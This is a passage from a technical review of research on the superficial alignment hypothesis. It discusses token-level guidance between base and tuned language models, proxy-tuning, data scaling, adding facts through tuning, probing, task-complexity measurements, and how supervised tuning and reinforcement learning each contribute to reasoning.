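Words that Shen and colleagues' classifier labels as planning made up 33.3% of the replacements, compared with 1.9% of the base model's text. The other two-thirds of the replacements had to do with carrying out a step. In one answer about goals in a football match, the 8B model supplied "Hmm", "Wait" and "But", and the base model went back over an ambiguous clause. The 8B model also supplied the plus sign in the closing sum, 6 + 10.

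### Was the knowledge already there?

People who consider the change superficial can reasonably reply that "Wait" is the same word in every problem, so it contains no information about any particular problem. If writing it turns a wrong answer into a right one, any problem-specific information in the answer must have come from the base model. On this view, the experiments support the superficial reading because they show how little the base model was missing.

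Several results fit the reply, including the letter puzzle and Sinii and colleagues' finding that adding "To" to the end of a prompt raised mathematics scores by 10 points or more. *Sparse but Critical* adds that reinforcement learning rarely makes the model pick a token that the base model considered very unlikely. Where the two models' predictions differed substantially, the base model had given the trained model's top choice less than a 1% chance in only about 5% of cases for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL. The paper describes this as selection rather than invention, although it allows that the rare exceptions may be important. Venhoff and colleagues likewise attribute the reasoning steps of models trained with reinforcement learning to the base model, but not those of models trained on another model's solutions.

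The reply is convincing when the inserted words are generic and their source couldn't have solved the problem alone. The letter puzzle seems to meet both conditions. The swaps on AIME meet neither, because a model that can often solve the problem chooses each token after reading the working so far. If three tokens are plausible at each position, each choice carries about 1.6 bits, so 13 choices could carry about 20 bits. Specifying an AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, takes only 10. The small number of tokens therefore doesn't by itself rule out that they convey something about the solution, though the trained model is surely not sending the answer in code.

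The base model also has to choose all 13 of those tokens correctly in the same attempt, which can be very unlikely even when each choice is fairly likely. If it gave each token a one-in-three chance, it would get all of them right about once in 1.6 million attempts. This example exaggerates the difficulty, since the base model solves about 5% of the problems unaided and many different solutions lead to the same answer.

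The reply doesn't cover every case. When Wang and colleagues tried their training on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 base model, it solved only about 1% of the training problems and often fell into repetition. They first had to tune it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Choosing better tokens at the forks helps only if the model can reach a correct answer from some of them. This is clearest with facts. Changing a connecting word won't make a model name a chief executive appointed after its training ended, but swapping a single token could supply the name, and that would be a real transfer of knowledge even if every other token in a long answer stayed the same.

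Researchers could separate these possibilities by repeating the swaps but accepting only tokens from a fixed list of connecting and planning words, with no digits, operators, names or technical terms. Any remaining gain would have to come from the base model's knowledge together with the other model's choice of which word to use and when. If most of the gain disappeared, the swapped tokens had probably been supplying parts of the solution.

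## What do these results show about the superficial alignment hypothesis?

Researchers use "superficial alignment hypothesis" for at least three claims: that tuning changes few tokens, that it adds no knowledge, and that a change that takes few resources can make a base model behave like its tuned version. Zhou and colleagues' original wording is closest to the claim about knowledge, but researchers often cite evidence for one claim to support another.

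None of the claims implies the others. Changing a single token can supply a new fact. Tuning a model to answer in rhyme changes most of its words without teaching it anything about the world. Adding knowledge can also take very little text, since one sentence in a prompt can supply a name.

| Claim | Guidance results that would support it | Guidance results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
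| Tuning changes few tokens | Applying the offset at a few positions gives the full gain | The gain disappears unless the offset acts at many positions |
| Tuning adds no knowledge | The guided model succeeds only where a good prompt or more attempts would let the large base model succeed | The guided model states facts that appear only in the small model's tuning data |
| The tuned behavior is cheap to reach | A tiny or barely trained small model closes the gap as well as a larger one | The gap closes only with a large, extensively trained helper |

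Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems changes far fewer tokens than chat tuning does. In *Sparse but Critical*, the predictions before and after reinforcement learning were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO recipe and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Counting changed tokens is therefore an odd way to measure how superficial tuning is, because training a model to solve competition problems would count as more superficial than training it to chat.

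The evidence on knowledge varies with the tuning data. For chat models, Mitchell and colleagues' results support the claim, since most of the gain in factual accuracy came from larger pretraining. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems also seems to add few facts. It raised Qwen3-4B's score on Zhang and colleagues' problems from 40.6% to 51.3%, but its score on the MMLU exam questions rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%. If the news articles caused GPT-3.5's small gain on recent news, that gain counts against the claim.

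Evidence on how much guidance a model needs is also mixed. Adding one word to the prompt substantially improved a model's mathematics scores, but in Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, the offset from a 1.5B model closed much less of the gap than the offset from a 14B model.

### Why a successful offset does not confirm the hypothesis

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* lists proxy-tuning among the evidence for the hypothesis. The reasoning is presumably that if a small model's offset can replace tuning the large model, tuning can't have taught the large model much.

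But an offset can contain new knowledge as well as style. Suppose a developer tunes a 7B model on the manual for a new programming language, and the resulting offset enables a 70B model to write programs in that language. Guidance would then work because tuning added knowledge. So successful guidance shows that the small model's change is useful to the large one, but not whether that change is in style or knowledge.

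A failed offset doesn't refute the hypothesis either. It may fail because two models learn different styles, or because the small model's errors outweigh a useful change. To test the hypothesis, researchers need to control what the small model could have learned. The experiment with a small model trained on a single mathematics problem came close to doing this, but the gain was too small to be conclusive.

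### Does more tuning data improve only the style?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether a few examples are enough. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take two steps to answer. Scores roughly followed a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

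Here P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, though this can't continue forever because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

To see what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers from Llama 3 models tuned on 0, 100, 1,000 and all available examples. GPT-4o checked each answer for format and reasoning errors, and also checked the mathematics answers for arithmetic errors. Format errors leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. They conclude that the hypothesis describes style and format well but is at best an oversimplification for reasoning.

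Another comparison used two versions of Llama 3 8B, one tuned on 1,000 of LIMA's general examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task. GPT-4o judged which version gave the better answer. In the table, the remaining judgments were ties or cases where GPT-4o found neither answer better.

| Test | Accuracy, general examples | Accuracy, task examples | GPT-4o preferred general | GPT-4o preferred task |
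|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM, the language-model judge overwhelmingly preferred the chat-style answers, although far fewer of them were correct. High ratings from such a judge are therefore weak evidence that a few examples, or an offset, have taught a model everything that tuning would.

However, the falling number of reasoning errors doesn't show that tuning created the ability to reason. The closely related Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.3% on GSM with five worked examples in its prompt and no tuning, which is better than Llama 3 8B did after tuning on 1,000 GSM examples. Some of the improvement from more data may therefore come from drawing out an ability the model already had, which a good prompt could also do. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they say that models may improve their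 reasoning or learn to apply it more effectively.

### Can tuning add facts?

Raghavendra and colleagues also wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ended. They asked a direct question about each event, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. To answer the two-step question, the model must combine a new fact with one it could have learned in pretraining.

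They tuned two models on the direct questions and their answers. One was the base model, and the other had already learned to answer two-step questions about older facts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Direct, before | Direct, after | Two-step, before | Two-step, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 65 | 12 | 37 |
| Already tuned on two-step questions | 32 | 81 | 27 | 55 |

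The direct scores mostly measure memorization, because the models trained on the same questions. The two-step questions are a fairer test, and both models improved on them by 25 points or more. Supervised tuning can therefore add facts that a model can use. This contradicts the claim that tuning never adds knowledge, but not the narrower claim that ordinary chat tuning adds little, since few chat datasets are designed to teach recent news.

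How the training data present a fact also matters. When the already tuned model was trained on plain descriptions of the events instead, its direct score rose only from 32% to 34%, and its two-step score from 27% to 39%. Liu and colleagues' small model was also trained on plain text, in the form of news articles, which may be one reason its offset helped GPT-3.5 so little.

### Does tuning change what a model represents or how it answers?

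Benchmark scores can't distinguish a model that lacks a piece of information from one that has it but doesn't use it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tried to separate these cases in six base models and their tuned versions. He trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal numbers, and compared their predictions with the models' answers.

When the task was to say whether a statement was true, including statements containing "not", probes could detect the truth almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and tuning corrected them. This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, because the models already represented the truth and tuning taught them to report it.

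Tuning had the opposite effect when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes again did well, but the models' answers often favored the wrong label, and tuning lowered their sensitivity by 0.34 on average. On this scale, 0 means a model can't distinguish the two kinds of text, and 1 means its average evidence for them differs by one standard deviation. However, simple word counts could also separate these texts, so the probes' success doesn't show that the models had learned much about authorship in pretraining.

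Laubrock also combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another. For the two models with saved copies from each stage of training, the change in authorship judgments came from the early layers and the change in true-or-false judgments came from the middle layers. Tuning can therefore leave a model's information largely intact and still change much more than its final layer, where *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* looked for superficial knowledge.

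### Can a prompt recover an aligned answer?

Another test of whether tuning adds anything is to look for aligned answers among those the base model can give. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* did this with 434 questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA's data, using 7B Llama 2 and Mistral models.

Samples from Llama 2 Chat resembled each other more than samples from the base model did, but the base model's answers rarely contained useful information that the Chat model's lacked. The Chat model's answers were much longer, and each one tended to combine points that the base model spread over several answers. On controversial questions, the base model usually argued for yes or no, while the Chat model usually presented both sides.

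The researchers then prompted the base model with example answers and hints, took five samples and measured how similar they were to an aligned answer. They calculated similarity as the number of word stems two answers share, divided by the number of distinct stems across the two. For Llama 2, the prompted base model reached 0.33 on LIMA's questions, compared with an average of 0.34 between two Chat answers. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. They conclude that alignment doesn't extend what the base model can do as an assistant.

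This comparison favors the base model because the measure appears to take the best of the base model's five samples but the average for the Chat model. A more serious problem is that the strongest hints were GPT-4's summaries of the answer that the base model was supposed to reproduce. The base model could expand a summary into a good answer, but the summary already contained the points to include. Choosing the relevant points and weighing both sides may be a large part of what alignment teaches.

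### Measuring how much information tuning needs

A summary of the aligned answer makes a prompt far more powerful than three general examples do, but both count as prompting. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* offers a way to compare such methods by counting the information each one adds. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, it defines task complexity as

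C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, given θ, ≥ δ }

This is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The hypothesis is then that a short program is enough for many tasks that would need a very long one without the pretrained model. The definition sets no limit on what counts as short, so the paper reports the best score at each length.

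Under this definition, a hint that summarizes the aligned answer doesn't count as a short prompt. The program has to work on new questions, so it would also have to contain the models that write and summarize the aligned answers.

No method can compute the exact length of the shortest program, so the paper finds upper limits by building programs. Some contain a prompt, some contain training examples and tune the model when they run, and others contain the weights of an adapter, a small set of additions to the model. The model compresses the text, so examples it predicts well take up little space. Each adapter weight counts as 16 bits unless the method learns to store it in fewer. The program's length also includes the Python script, but not standard software libraries.

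Some of the programs are very short. A 545-byte program (4,358 bits) raised Olmo 3 32B's score on GSM to 72.2%, whereas none of the three pretrained models tested scored above 29.6% without help. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%. For Olmo 3 7B, a 3,992-bit program raised a measure of translation quality from 22.6 to 34.4.

Reaching the best score can take a much longer program. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3B model, needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its highest GSM score. Olmo 3 7B needed about 0.6 megabytes for GSM and 3 megabytes for a test of instruction following. After post-training, which includes supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference, though the paper's conclusion gives a figure of less than a kilobyte. Post-training therefore makes good performance much easier to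 reach, partly by storing in the weights what a program would otherwise have to supply.

Some of this reduction may come from familiarity with the tests, because the post-training data included training material for both benchmarks. The pretrained versions also seem to predate an intermediate stage of training, which used 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3, so the comparison may credit post-training with what the model learned in that stage. No program in the study raised the pretrained SmolLM3's GSM score above 58.4%, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%, so the results don't show that all of the final model's abilities came from pretraining.

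Under this definition, Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that scores keep rising with more data no longer contradicts the hypothesis, because reaching a higher score may take a longer program. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend but also weaker, since it no longer predicts that a few examples will be enough for top performance.

### How long is a guidance program?

A program that uses guidance has to include the small tuned and untuned models, because the large base model doesn't contain them. At 16 bits per weight, two 7B models take up 28 gigabytes. The table compares this with other ways of adapting a large model.

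| What the program adds | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| The short GSM program for Olmo 3 32B | 545 bytes |
| The paper's largest set of training examples, compressed | 4 megabytes |
| A new output matrix for Llama 2 7B | 260 megabytes |
| Two 1B models, for guidance | 4 gigabytes |
| Two 7B models, for guidance | 28 gigabytes |

By this measure, guidance takes an extremely large number of bytes to adapt a model, and its success is little evidence of whether far fewer would be enough. Most of those 28 gigabytes probably duplicate information already in the large base model, so they aren't evidence that tuning added much information either.

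Guidance can hardly ever be the shortest program when the training data are available. A guidance program could be shorter if it stored the small untuned model and the training examples, then tuned the small model when it ran. But a program with those examples could tune the large model directly and leave out the small one, which would make it shorter still. Direct tuning also usually gives a higher score.

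Task complexity doesn't include the computing time and memory needed for training, which guidance reduces. People who say a tuned model's behavior is easy to reach may mean that it takes little information or that it takes little hardware, and proxy-tuning is evidence only for the claim about hardware.

The corrected output matrix is also large by this standard, although *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* counts everything it can do as superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* tested output-layer tuning on Olmo 3 7B and found that it gave neither short programs nor high GSM scores. So a change to only one layer can still require a lot of information.

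### Form from examples, reasoning from rewards

Most of this evidence concerns supervised tuning, but many newer models also go through reinforcement learning. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, studied what each stage contributes. They inserted errors, such as a wrong operation or a missing step, into GSM solutions, tuned OLMo 2 1B on them, and then trained it with GRPO on the original problems.

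Supervised tuning alone gave 43.6% accuracy with correct solutions and an average of 13.8% when every solution contained an error. GRPO then raised accuracy to about 60% in both cases. These figures count a problem as solved if either of two attempts is correct.

They then replaced the solutions with very short examples that showed only the layout of an answer. Some were deliberately wrong, such as one that gave 655 + 115 as 26.

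| Supervised tuning before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Full set of correct GSM solutions | 60.7% |
| 8 correct layout examples | 60.9% |
| 8 incorrect layout examples | 69.3% |

Eight wrong sums can't have taught the model arithmetic. Misra and colleagues conclude that supervised tuning mainly teaches form, while the model finds the reasoning during reinforcement learning. They suggest that learning detailed solutions first may limit what the model tries later, which would explain why the full set did worse than the wrong sums. The 8-point difference between correct and incorrect layout examples is harder to explain and may mean that results vary considerably between runs. But nearly all the other layout-only starts also beat every start that used GSM solutions.

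The division is less clean than the conclusion suggests. Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, errors in the solutions used for supervised tuning lowered accuracy by 30 points, so the tuning had taught the model how to reason, though badly. GRPO then overrode that faulty reasoning.

Format also mattered unusually much in the scoring, because the evaluation accepted answers only in an exact format and the model trained without examples often got it wrong. With 32 attempts per problem, that model solved 80.1% of the problems, and models trained from the other starting points scored less than 10 points higher. Layout examples therefore seem to have mostly helped the model answer more reliably on problems it could already solve. The study also used only one 1B model and one set of arithmetic problems. A larger model may need less help with format, and harder problems may require reasoning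 that GRPO can't produce from such a simple starting point.

Guidance could help test the division between form and reasoning. Researchers could compute the offset by taking the small model after GRPO and subtracting the version trained only on the layout examples, instead of the untuned one. The format that both versions learned would largely cancel, so the large base model would have to get it from a few examples in its prompt. If the offset still improved the answers, the gain would have to come mainly from what reinforcement learning changed.
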